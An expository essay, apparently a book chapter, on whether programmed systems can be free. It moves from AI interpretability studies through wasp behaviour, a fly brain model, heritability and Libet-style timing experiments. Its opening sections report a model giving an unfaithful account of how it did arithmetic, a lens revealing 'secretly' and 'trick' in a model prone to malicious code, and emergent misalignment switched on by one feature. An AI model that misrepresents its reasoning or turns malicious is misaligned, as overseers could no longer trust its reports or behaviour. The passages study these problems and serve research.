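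METR's conclusion about the agents' aim depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked, which developers call a chain of thought. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of this text, so many and so long that it relied on other AI systems to read much of it, and it describes those systems as often unreliable. It could at least compare the agents' reasoning with their actions, but a model's description of its own workings is not always so easy to check. The best-known example of a wrong description is a model's account of how it did a sum.

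### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model correctly added 36 and 59, and when asked how, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found a different method inside the model, and no carried 1. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another set dealt only with the last digits and used a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

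They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learned what an explanation of a sum looks like from the many explanations people had written in its training text, while its way of adding developed because it helped to predict numbers. Its account was therefore a good description of how people add. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in places with no visible sum. For example, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, it helped the model predict that the year would be 1995.

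A single neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, so to make these findings Lindsey and colleagues built a second model in which 30 million features replaced the neurons. Many of these features corresponded to something a person could name. The researchers traced which features influenced which on a particular prompt, then tested the result by intervening in the original model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led the model to answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

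In another example, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with a first line ending in "grab it". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. They had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme, since it produces one word at a time. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

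The same study reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and the published examples are ones that worked. They are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but they reveal little about how it does most things.

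### A lens for unspoken words

A more recent method looks for what a model could say at a given moment, whether or not it says it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. Let h be the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at some middle layer. The researchers measure how a tiny change in h would change the lists at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 pieces of text gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer. They then calculate

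lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the table of weights that turns a final list into scores, and norm adjusts the size of the numbers. In other words, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with their average effect and then reads off words in the usual way. The top-scoring words are the ones that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In a model with a tendency to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

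Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that it can't report. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic says that when researchers blocked this small set, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more advanced abilities. This might help explain why Claude described the school method when it explained its arithmetic, if the method it actually used was part of the processing it couldn't report. Nobody has shown that this is what happened with the sum, though, and the two studies looked mainly at different models.

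The lens can only find ideas that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the results also don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Does a model become less free as people learn to read it?

How much of a language model's programming can be read depends on what someone wants to read and who is trying to read it. Premise 4, that the programming is too complex to read, is therefore too general. The developer can look up any weight and follow every multiplication, but attempts to explain a particular answer in words fail more often than they succeed. An outsider may be unable to try at all. Nadaf could download Qwen2.5-14B and experiment on it at will, whereas METR's investigators had to work on site at OpenAI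 and leave some details out of their report.

How much of a model's programming can be read also changes with time. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment early in 2025 without knowing what caused it, and within months Wang and colleagues had found a feature that could turn it on and off. Being able to read the programming is still well short of being able to control it. Nadaf tried to remove the misalignment by editing the weights after training, but the underlying tendency remained. Even a full explanation might not let us predict the model's answers without running it, if those answers are irreducible in the way that Rule 30's middle column seems to be. But on the modest reading, premise 4 means only that complexity hides the programming, which is partly true of language models today and may become less true.

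The ambitious reading, in which complexity makes the agent free, has the much stranger consequence that an agent can lose freedom merely because people learn how it works. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had been free because nobody could read its program, it would have lost some of its freedom in writing rhymes when Lindsey and colleagues published their study on 27 March 2025, although none of its weights had changed. Understanding a system does give people power over it, and being in another's power is arguably a loss of freedom. The researchers used what they had learned to make the model end its lines with words they chose. But the line changed because they inserted a word, and merely knowing about the planned "rabbit" would have left the poem as it was.

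A sceptic about machines could instead reply that a full reading of a model's programming would take nothing away, because it would show that there had never been an agent there. Josep Curto, another expert who commented on Betley's experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, said that the model has no free will and is only predicting text from patterns of probability. Training did teach the model to predict text, but that doesn't explain how the model does it, so it isn't enough to show that the model has no free will. When it wrote the rhyme, it did this partly by settling on the last word and then building the line to reach it.

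The sceptic's reply is still serious, because reading a model's programming could show that it doesn't weigh reasons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic stored table. It might seem from outside to weigh reasons, but anyone who opened it would find only the table and rightly conclude that it had never weighed anything. Christian List would also have reason to stop attributing choices to a model if researchers explained all of its behaviour without mentioning goals or plans. They would have corrected a mistake about the model without making it any less free.

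So far the readings don't look much like Block's list. The explanations that worked best refer to Texas, a planned rhyme and the size of a sum, so they describe intermediate steps that carry out part of the reasoning. They concern short tasks, however, and a system can plan a line of verse without having lasting goals. The persona results also make it unclear whether an agent would be the model or the character it is currently producing. Wang and colleagues made the ordinary GPT-4o answer maliciously by turning up one feature, without changing its weights, so the same weights can produce either a helpful assistant or a malicious character.

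## The digger wasp and the claim that human behaviour is preprogrammed

Philosophers and computer scientists have long told a story about a digger wasp that, like Ned Block's conversation machine, seems to weigh reasons until someone looks more closely. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket for her young to eat and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there while she goes inside for what looks like a sensible inspection, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the usual version, she never learns, and an observer once made her repeat the visit forty times.

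*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Dean Wooldridge, an American engineer, retold it in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett used the wasp to express a fear about free will, that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. Dennett thought the fear exaggerated, but it is close to step 6 of the argument, that human beings follow their programming but seem not to because it is so complex.

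### What the wasps did

Fabre fooled one wasp forty times, and others in the same colony were just as persistent. He then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away, where a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions without explaining why. He believed that God had given each species its instincts, and he used his insects to argue against evolution.

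George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who accepted evolution, repeated the test with an American species. Their wasp went back into her burrow four times on the first day and then dragged the grasshopper straight in. She needed about as many trials the next day, and on the last day she made seven visits before she broke the routine. So she could change her behaviour, but she showed no sign of remembering the change overnight. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although Keijzer found that Wooldridge's probable source reported it immediately after Fabre's.

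Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen different places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore real and fairly common, but not every wasp does it.

Repeating the burrow visit is not obviously stupid either. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the burrow to turn round before they pull the prey in, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn a new movement. He also watched a wasp on a steep sandy slope whose caterpillar slid away on its own six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

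These wasps are not as rigid as the story suggests, but they may still be following a program in the executing sense. Suppose a wasp's routine is:

1. Leave the prey at the entrance, go in and come out.
2. If the prey is still there, pull it in.
3. If it has moved, fetch it and add 1 to a count.
4. If the count is below 4, return to step 1. Otherwise drag the prey straight in.

A wasp with this routine would behave much like the Peckhams' wasp on her first day. Nobody has shown that wasps count their failures, but a program that does so can break out of a loop, so breaking out is no evidence that a wasp is not following a program. Wooldridge's readers made the opposite mistake when they took the loop as evidence that the wasp was a mechanism, because it shows only that, if she is one, she handles this trick badly.

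### A model of the fly's brain

Fabre and his successors had to guess at the wasp's program from her behaviour. Fruit fly researchers can start from the wiring, because *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) mapped the connections in an entire adult fly brain. The map contains 139,255 neurons from a single seven-day-old female, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

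Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map into a working model of about 127,000 neurons. Two equations govern each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is how far the neuron's voltage has risen above its resting level, in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and t is time in milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 to a neighbour's g for every synapse (point of contact) between them, or subtracts 0.275 if it is inhibitory. The input fades quickly, while v drifts towards it. Once v reaches 7, the neuron fires and v drops back to 0. With these numbers, a single signal arriving through about 160 synapses would make a resting neuron fire, whereas a connection with fewer synapses would need several signals close together.

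The researchers adjusted only the figure of 0.275 and took everything else from the wiring, predictions of which neurons are inhibitory, and earlier work on flies. They did not train the model to behave like a fly. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, it activated a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

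Earlier researchers had associated one group of taste neurons with attraction to weak salt. The model also predicted, unexpectedly, that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions held when Shiu and colleagues switched the neurons on with light in living flies.

Overall, experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test. That figure slightly exaggerates how good the model is. For 106 of the cell types, the model had to predict whether activating them would make a fly extend its proboscis, and most did not. The model was right about 101 of them, but answering "no" every time would have given 92 correct answers. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with such simple neurons.

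Since the map came from one fly and the tests used others, the feeding circuits must be very similar from fly to fly. This is good evidence that flies largely inherit them. But the wiring is only part of a fly's program. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no hunger or other internal state and none of the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is. In McCarthy's terms, the model has much of the fixed rule but little of the stored state.

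Later work has extended the approach to other behaviour. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used a reconstruction of a full fly brain to trace the circuits that connect touch-sensitive bristles on the head with grooming. The circuits are arranged by bristle location, which helps to explain how a fly aims its legs at the right spot.

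### Flies with nothing to respond to

Feeding and grooming begin with a taste or a touch, but Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied what flies do when nothing they can see changes. They glued each fly to a hook and let it beat its wings inside a plain white drum while an instrument measured its attempts to turn. The thirteen flies tested this way kept trying to turn left and right for half an hour.

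Maye and colleagues concluded that the flies' turns come mainly from a process in the brain that is largely deterministic but unstable, so that nobody can predict it exactly. The obvious alternative is random noise in the nervous system. If noise triggered turns at a steady average rate, the turns would be spaced like the clicks of a Geiger counter, but the flies had too many long gaps between turns. Noise with a fluctuating rate could produce those long gaps, so the researchers shuffled the order of each fly's gaps. Shuffling should have made no difference if each gap was independent of the ones before, but it did. Methods similar to weather forecasting also predicted the flies' turning better when they allowed small differences to grow.

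They say that this process "falsifies the notion of behavioral determinism", by which they mean the idea that an animal's surroundings determine what it does. Their experiment is strong evidence against that idea. As they recognise, it does not refute determinism in the philosophers' sense, because their own explanation relies on a largely deterministic process.

Surroundings can still strongly influence behaviour. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single feature of what a freely flying fly sees was enough to explain 93% of its turning decisions. This is compatible with the white drum result, since a fly in a white drum has almost no visual cues to respond to.

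The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who worked on the white-drum experiment, built a theory of free will on such findings. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), he argues that evolution favours some unpredictability because enemies exploit predictable animals. The tentacled snake, for example, startles a fish from one side so that the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. Brembs thinks that free will comes in degrees and has two stages. A partly random process in the brain generates possible actions, and the animal's desires and character then select one. He grants that unpredictability alone doesn't make anyone responsible, since we don't blame people for what they do during an epileptic seizure.

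Brembs goes further than his evidence when he says that brains can choose differently even when their circumstances *and history* are identical. He cites the geneticist Seymour Benzer, who released flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other. Most ran to the light and some did not, and when Benzer retested the two groups separately, each split in the same proportions as before. But a fly on its second run has a different history, because it has already run once. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, gave flies a choice between a bright and a dark passage and found that lasting individual preferences matter as well as spontaneity.

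A completely deterministic system can respond differently to the same situation. When the toy random number generator that chose words for a language model started from 8, its first draw selected "pan". If the model is given the same sentence again and the generator isn't reset, the next draw is about 0.63, which selects "cup". *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes real robots whose varied behaviour also comes from a purely deterministic process, although an observer can't make out its source.

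### Three meanings of "preprogrammed"

Calling behaviour preprogrammed can mean at least three things.

- *Fixed at birth.* An animal inherits its response to each situation, and experience does not change it. Fabre believed this of wasps.
- *Fixed by genes and history together.* What an animal inherited and everything that has happened to it since, including its present surroundings, allow only one action. This is determinism applied to behaviour.
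- *Produced by a mechanism.* Parts of the body, mainly the brain, produce the action by working in their usual way. The mechanism may include chance.

Genes and history can together determine behaviour that is not fixed at birth. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, male fruit flies raised with spiders varied more in their preference for left or right turns than flies raised without them. Their surroundings had changed how they behaved as adults, so their turning was not simply fixed at birth. Genes and history together might still determine every turn. If random events in the brain also played a part, genes and history would not determine the turns, but a mechanism would still produce them.

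Premise 5 is that behaviour comes from inherited and learned dispositions interacting with a person's surroundings. Since some dispositions are learned, the premise implies that not everything is fixed at birth. It is much less clear whether it means that genes and history allow only one action, or only that a mechanism produces the action.

### Skinner and Chomsky on surroundings

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) is the fullest statement of the view that surroundings control human behaviour. His main idea was reinforcement, in which the consequences of an action make it more likely to happen again. A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often, and a child who gets attention by shouting shouts more. Skinner thought that such consequences, acting on a body that evolution had shaped, explain what people do without any need for an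 inner chooser, which he called "autonomous man".

Skinner's account of why people believe in autonomous man closely resembles premise 4. He thought people appeal to an inner chooser only when they don't know what caused the behaviour, and that less behaviour is left to explain this way as science finds the causes. He noticed that praise works similarly. A driver who keeps to the speed limit gets little credit if a police car is behind her, and more if nobody can see why she is driving so carefully. Skinner wanted people to stop defending an imaginary freedom and to design surroundings that would make them behave better.

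The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in the *New York Review of Books* that December. He objected that Skinner had no scientific evidence for such sweeping claims, and that Skinner's technical terms lost their meaning when he applied them to people instead of rats. Chomsky had illustrated the problem in his 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. If a woman looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled her response. But she could have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging too low, or that it reminded her of a camping trip. In each case Skinner could name a different property as the stimulus, but only after hearing what she said, so his explanation could not predict her remark.

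Skinner could answer that her past reinforcement explains why she noticed the style of the painting and not the wallpaper. That may be true, but then much of the explanation lies in what her past has left in her rather than in her surroundings. Two people in front of the same painting will say different things, just as two checkers programs with different coefficients will make different moves from the same position.

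Chomsky also argued that people constantly produce and understand sentences they have never heard before, and that children learn to do this from a limited sample of speech. He inferred that people inherit much of the structure of language. He therefore thought that more of the mind is fixed at birth than Skinner did, but he was also much more sympathetic to the idea that people are free. These views are consistent because an inherited grammar would limit which strings of words are possible sentences without determining which one somebody says, just as the rules of checkers limit a player's moves without determining which one the player makes.

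Chomsky's reply seriously damages the claim that surroundings control what people do. It is much weaker against the claim that genes and history together determine behaviour, because the woman's remark might follow from her genes, her whole past and the painting even if no psychologist could ever work out how.

### What heritability measures

Reports that a trait is "50% genetic" can make it seem that genes control people if their surroundings don't. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues combined almost every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The studies covered 17,804 traits, from height and eye conditions to temperament and alcohol problems, and their average heritability was 49%.

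Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with genetic differences among them. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. On average, identical twins correlated at 0.64 and fraternal twins at 0.34. If genes are the only reason that identical twins are more alike, the gap between these figures reflects half of the genetic effect, so doubling it gives the heritability:

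genes: 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60

surroundings that twins share: (2 × 0.34) − 0.64 = 0.04

everything else: 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The 49% is lower than the 60% because it averages the separate studies' reported estimates, and Polderman and colleagues show that the way those studies chose their statistical models tends to push the estimates down. Critics of twin studies say that people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes look more important than they are.

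Neither figure measures how much of one person's behaviour comes from her genes. The psychologist Turkheimer (2015) points out in *The Heritability of Everything* that having two arms has a heritability of zero. Genes play a large part in growing arms, but almost everyone has two, and the few exceptions are mostly due to accidents. Heritability can also change when nobody's genes do. Suppose genetic differences and differences in schooling each account for half of the variation in reading skill in a town. If every child then gets exactly the same schooling, the heritability rises from 50% to 100%, although reading still depends just as much on being taught.

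If genes explain 49% of behaviour, the other 51% comes from surroundings, chance events and errors of measurement, so it is also a mistake to treat it as the share left for free will. A heritability of 100% wouldn't rule out free will. Even if a dislike of alcohol were entirely heritable in some population, List would still have a reason for ordering something else.

The studies also measure traits, such as how anxious people are, rather than single decisions. Turkheimer expects people with more similar genes to be more alike in everything, including whether they are fans of beach volleyball, without there being any genes for volleyball. Even if he is right, a fan's genes don't determine whether she will watch tonight's match or have dinner with her sister.

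### Whether a mechanism threatens free will

The claim that human behaviour is preprogrammed is false if "preprogrammed" means fixed at birth. Newborn babies suck and grasp without being taught, but they have to learn to speak, and any healthy baby who grows up among Finnish speakers will learn Finnish. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, but still differ in temperament and much else.

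Whether genes and history together allow only one action is an open question. The evidence about flies and twins cannot settle it, because the answer depends partly on whether chance events in the brain ever affect what people do. If genes and history do allow only one action, incompatibilists will conclude that nobody is free.

A mechanism very plausibly produces human behaviour. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, for example, make some patients gamble compulsively, and the urge often fades when doctors lower the dose. People who think that a non-physical mind acts on the brain can say that the drug interferes only with the brain, but they would then have to explain why it changes what patients want and not just how well they act on their wishes.

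A mechanism is at work in the patient, but one is equally at work in a woman who visits a casino once a year and leaves when she has lost fifty pounds, so this example doesn't show that a mechanism takes away freedom. Unlike the patient, she stops when she loses money. Compatibilists such as Fischer and Ravizza would say that her mechanism responds to reasons and his has partly stopped doing so. On their view, free will requires a mechanism like hers.

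Some libertarians can accept that a mechanism is involved, as long as it leaves more than one action open until the person decides. In Brembs's two stages, chance comes early, when options occur to the person. If her character then determines which option she takes, an incompatibilist can object that she had no choice once the options had occurred to her. Libertarians who hold that the agent herself causes her choices would deny that a mechanism fully explains them.

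Sceptics such as Galen Strawson will reply that the woman at the casino didn't make the mechanism that lets her walk away, just as the patient didn't choose what the drug did to him. That is true, but it would be equally true if she had no such mechanism and had been born with a sensible soul instead.

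## Libet's experiment and the timing of choice

If a mechanism in the brain produces people's actions, it may be under way before they know what they are about to do. Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, tried to measure this. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of the brain activity leading to a movement with the moment people first notice that they want to move.

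### The clock and the wrist

The results come from five students. Each watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the student could bend her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions the researchers also asked her to let the urge come on its own, without planning. A few seconds after moving, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

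Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. Other brain activity hides the build-up in a recording of a single movement, so Libet and colleagues averaged 40 recordings at a time, aligned at the moment the muscle became active. They sorted these series of 40 partly by the shape of the build-up. The times below are averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

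| Kind of series | Number of series | Build-up began | Urge reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| All spontaneous, longer build-up | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| All spontaneous, shorter build-up | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

People usually quote the gap in the second row, about a third of a second. The gap in the third row depends on how one defines the start of a build-up. The researchers got 87 milliseconds when they judged the start of the main rise by eye, but 334 milliseconds when they used the point where the last 90% of the area under the curve began.

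The reported times are also uncertain. To test the students' accuracy, Libet and colleagues gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments. On average, the students placed these pulses 47 milliseconds too early, so their urges may have come closer to 150 milliseconds before the movement than to 200. The students also placed their awareness of *actually moving* 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were noticing the brain's command to the muscle. But perhaps people can't time such brief experiences to within a tenth of a second, and nobody can check a reported urge against the urge itself.

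### Why the order seemed to matter

Libet (1999) wrote that, on the traditional view, conscious will should appear before the build-up of brain activity or as it starts, and so command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet reasoned that the intention could cause the brain's preparation only if it came first. Otherwise, it had to be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it". The intention came second, and many readers concluded that the brain decides and the person learns of the decision later.

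This conclusion doesn't follow from the order alone. If the build-up causes the urge and the urge causes the movement, the urge still makes a difference, as the kitchen robot's pain did in the working design. To show that the urge has no effect, an experiment would have to establish that people would move in the same way without it. Libet's data contain a hint of this, since three of the five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them. So an urge may not always be necessary, but it could still contribute when it occurs.

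Libet still thought free will was possible. He thought that people who felt an urge 150 to 200 milliseconds before a movement had time to consciously veto it, and his students reported suppressing some urges. He and his colleagues also said that their evidence did not rule out conscious control over actions that people deliberate about first.

### Predictions from scans and single neurons

A gap of a third of a second is so short that critics can attribute it to errors in reading the clock. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported a much longer gap. People lay in a scanner that tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, and watched a letter on a screen change every half second. When they felt like it, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been showing when they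 decided. A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity tended to go with each button.

Patterns at the very front of the brain carried information about the choice seven seconds before people reported making it. Changes in the blood lag behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds.

The accuracy of the predictions is less impressive than how early they came. The study's graphs show the early predictions staying at or below about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The brain may have already settled the choice and the scanner read it poorly, or there may have been only a slight leaning towards one button, which the person could still go against. Soon and colleagues favour an early, unconscious decision, but an accuracy this low doesn't rule out a leaning.

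Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) raised the question of whether "we" means our conscious selves or the whole system of brain, body and mind. That question would remain even if early brain activity settled the choice. If "we" means the whole system, the early activity is part of how we decide, not something that decides for us.

The neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues made much more accurate predictions in 2011. They recorded 1,019 single neurons in twelve patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, while the patients moved a finger whenever they liked. Many neurons, particularly in an area that helps to prepare movements, gradually changed their firing rate during the second and a half or so before the reported decision. Using 256 neurons in that area, a program could predict a decision on a single trial with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds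 before the patient reported it. The program predicted when patients would decide to move, whereas Soon and colleagues had predicted which of two buttons a person would press.

### Stopping in time

Libet's veto requires that people can still stop after the build-up has begun. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* by having people play a game against a computer. The person tried to press a button with her foot while a light was green. The computer monitored her brain activity for signs of a coming movement and turned the light red to stop her. If the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, people could cancel it, even though the readiness potential had started. If it changed later, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the group that built the system,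 adds that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next.

So the build-up does not commit anyone to moving, which removes the most alarming interpretation of Libet's result, that the act is inevitable once the build-up starts. But this doesn't establish the veto Libet had in mind, since people in the duel stopped because a light turned red. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won’t*, let people choose for themselves whether to press a key quickly or hold back for a moment. Brain activity from before the signal to respond predicted which they did. Stopping apparently has causes in the brain just as moving does, as anyone who thinks brains produce decisions should expect. Libet's veto could protect free will only if it had no such causes or if having them didn't matter. But if having them didn't matter, the causes of the original urge were no threat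 to free will either, and no veto was needed.

### How noise can look like a decision

All this assumes that the build-up is the brain preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of it is random fluctuation. In their model, a quantity in the brain rises and falls, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. At each small step:

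new level = old level + push − (leak × old level) + noise

The push represents the instruction to move at some point. The leak removes a fixed share of whatever has built up, and the noise is a random amount that can be positive or negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push adds 1 at each step, the leak removes a tenth of the level, and the threshold is 13. Without noise, the level settles at 10, where the leak removes exactly what the push adds. It never reaches 13, so the person never moves. If the level starts at 10 and the noise over four steps is +2, −1, +2 and +1, the level goes to 12, 10.8, 12.7 and 13.4, and the person moves at the fourth step. With different noise, the person would have moved earlier or later.

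The noise explains the timing, but the smooth build-up comes from the averaging. If someone records the water level at a rock for a few seconds before each wave that covers it, the average of those recordings will rise towards the end, even though nothing in the sea was preparing to cover the rock. The average rises because she kept only the stretches that ended in a high wave, and because the water level changes gradually, so it was usually already fairly high the moment before. Libet likewise kept only the stretches that ended in a movement, and brain activity also changes gradually.

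In this model, the decision to move *now* is the crossing of the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report feeling the urge at about the same time. If the model is right, no decision had yet been made during most of the third of a second that supposedly separates the brain's decision from the person's knowledge of it.

Libet and his colleagues considered a threshold model in 1983, but argued that something would still have to start pushing the random activity in one direction when the build-up began, and that this trigger would be unconscious. The model that Schurger and colleagues proposed does not require such a trigger. The push in their model reaches a steady level early in the trial, and no special event marks the start of the average curve.

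They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same settings also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. The model also predicted that people would respond faster to a sudden cue if the constantly fluctuating level happened to be near the threshold. To test this, they repeated Libet's task but interrupted people at random with a click that meant "press now". Before the clicks that people answered fastest, brain activity had already drifted in the direction of a readiness potential. Because people couldn't foresee the clicks, this drift couldn't have been preparation for them.

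Even if the model fits well, some of the build-up may be real preparation, and the model was not designed to explain how Soon and colleagues could predict left from right. But the model does suggest another way to understand Fried's 80% accuracy. When the level is close to the threshold, it is likely to cross shortly, so a good forecast is possible before any decision is made.

### Choices that matter

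Nobody has a reason to bend her wrist now rather than two seconds from now, so it makes sense to let a fluctuation settle the timing. A choice with something at stake might work differently. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019), 18 people saw the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks, people pressed a key to choose which charity they would like to give $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key people pressed. The screens and the finger movements were the same in both kinds of block.

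People took an average of 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and one second over the others. Their choices agreed with ratings they had given the charities beforehand 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, about what chance would produce, when it didn't. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but no significant one before the deliberate choices.

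The researchers call the build-up before deliberate choices "strikingly absent", which slightly overstates the evidence. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and values below 1 favour no effect. In the first analysis, the values for deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which are weak evidence at most. A second analysis, with a different baseline, gave 0.332, just under the conventional threshold of one third for moderate evidence of no effect. Of the 18 participants, 14 had a significant build-up before arbitrary presses and 5 had one before deliberate presses. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of choice is much stronger than the evidence that deliberate choices have no build-up at all.

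The result still makes it risky to generalise from wrist movements to choices about charities, let alone crimes. It doesn't show that deliberate choices begin consciously, because the unconscious activity behind them may not appear in this signal. The two kinds of choice also aren't completely unrelated in the brain. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* describes scans of 26 people who worked out their own solutions to a puzzle. The brain regions involved overlapped with those that researchers associate with simple voluntary movements.

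### How well the timing has held up

Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese pooled the timing studies in 2021, in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. They found an overall order similar to Libet's, with brain activity first, then the reported urge, then the movement. Philosophers and lawyers had by then debated Libet's result for almost forty years, but only six studies had measured the gap between the brain activity and the urge in a way that the meta-analysis could use. The estimate of that gap was very uncertain.

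Work published since 2025 has further weakened the link between the build-up and conscious intention. *Probing for intentions* reports an experiment that interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move, rather than asking them to remember a clock. Contrary to earlier reports, their answers were not related to the build-up before the interruption. They were related to a change in brain activity, shortly before the interruption, over the area that controls the moving hand. The study concludes that the readiness potential does not mark the onset of a conscious intention, though people may have some access to the fluctuations when a task calls for it.

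In 2020 Park and colleagues reported that the build-up depends on the phase of a person's breathing. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* reanalysed their data from 52 people, added 17 new participants and some simulated data, and found no such effect. This result doesn't count for or against Schurger's model in particular, but it removes one candidate for a bodily rhythm that drives the build-up.

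### Reactions and reasons

Libet's experiment is poor evidence that human behaviour is a preprogrammed reaction to surroundings, because he designed it to leave people with nothing to react to. In this respect, his students were much like the flies in the white drum. If the students moved because of fluctuations inside their brains, their immediate surroundings did not determine when they moved.

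Their surroundings did explain why they moved at all, since a researcher had asked them to and they had understood and agreed. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* argues that intentions may contribute to action in other ways than by starting the movement, and the student's agreement is an example. She consciously decided to bend her wrist several dozen times that afternoon and left each exact moment to chance. We can't learn from the readiness potential how she made that decision.

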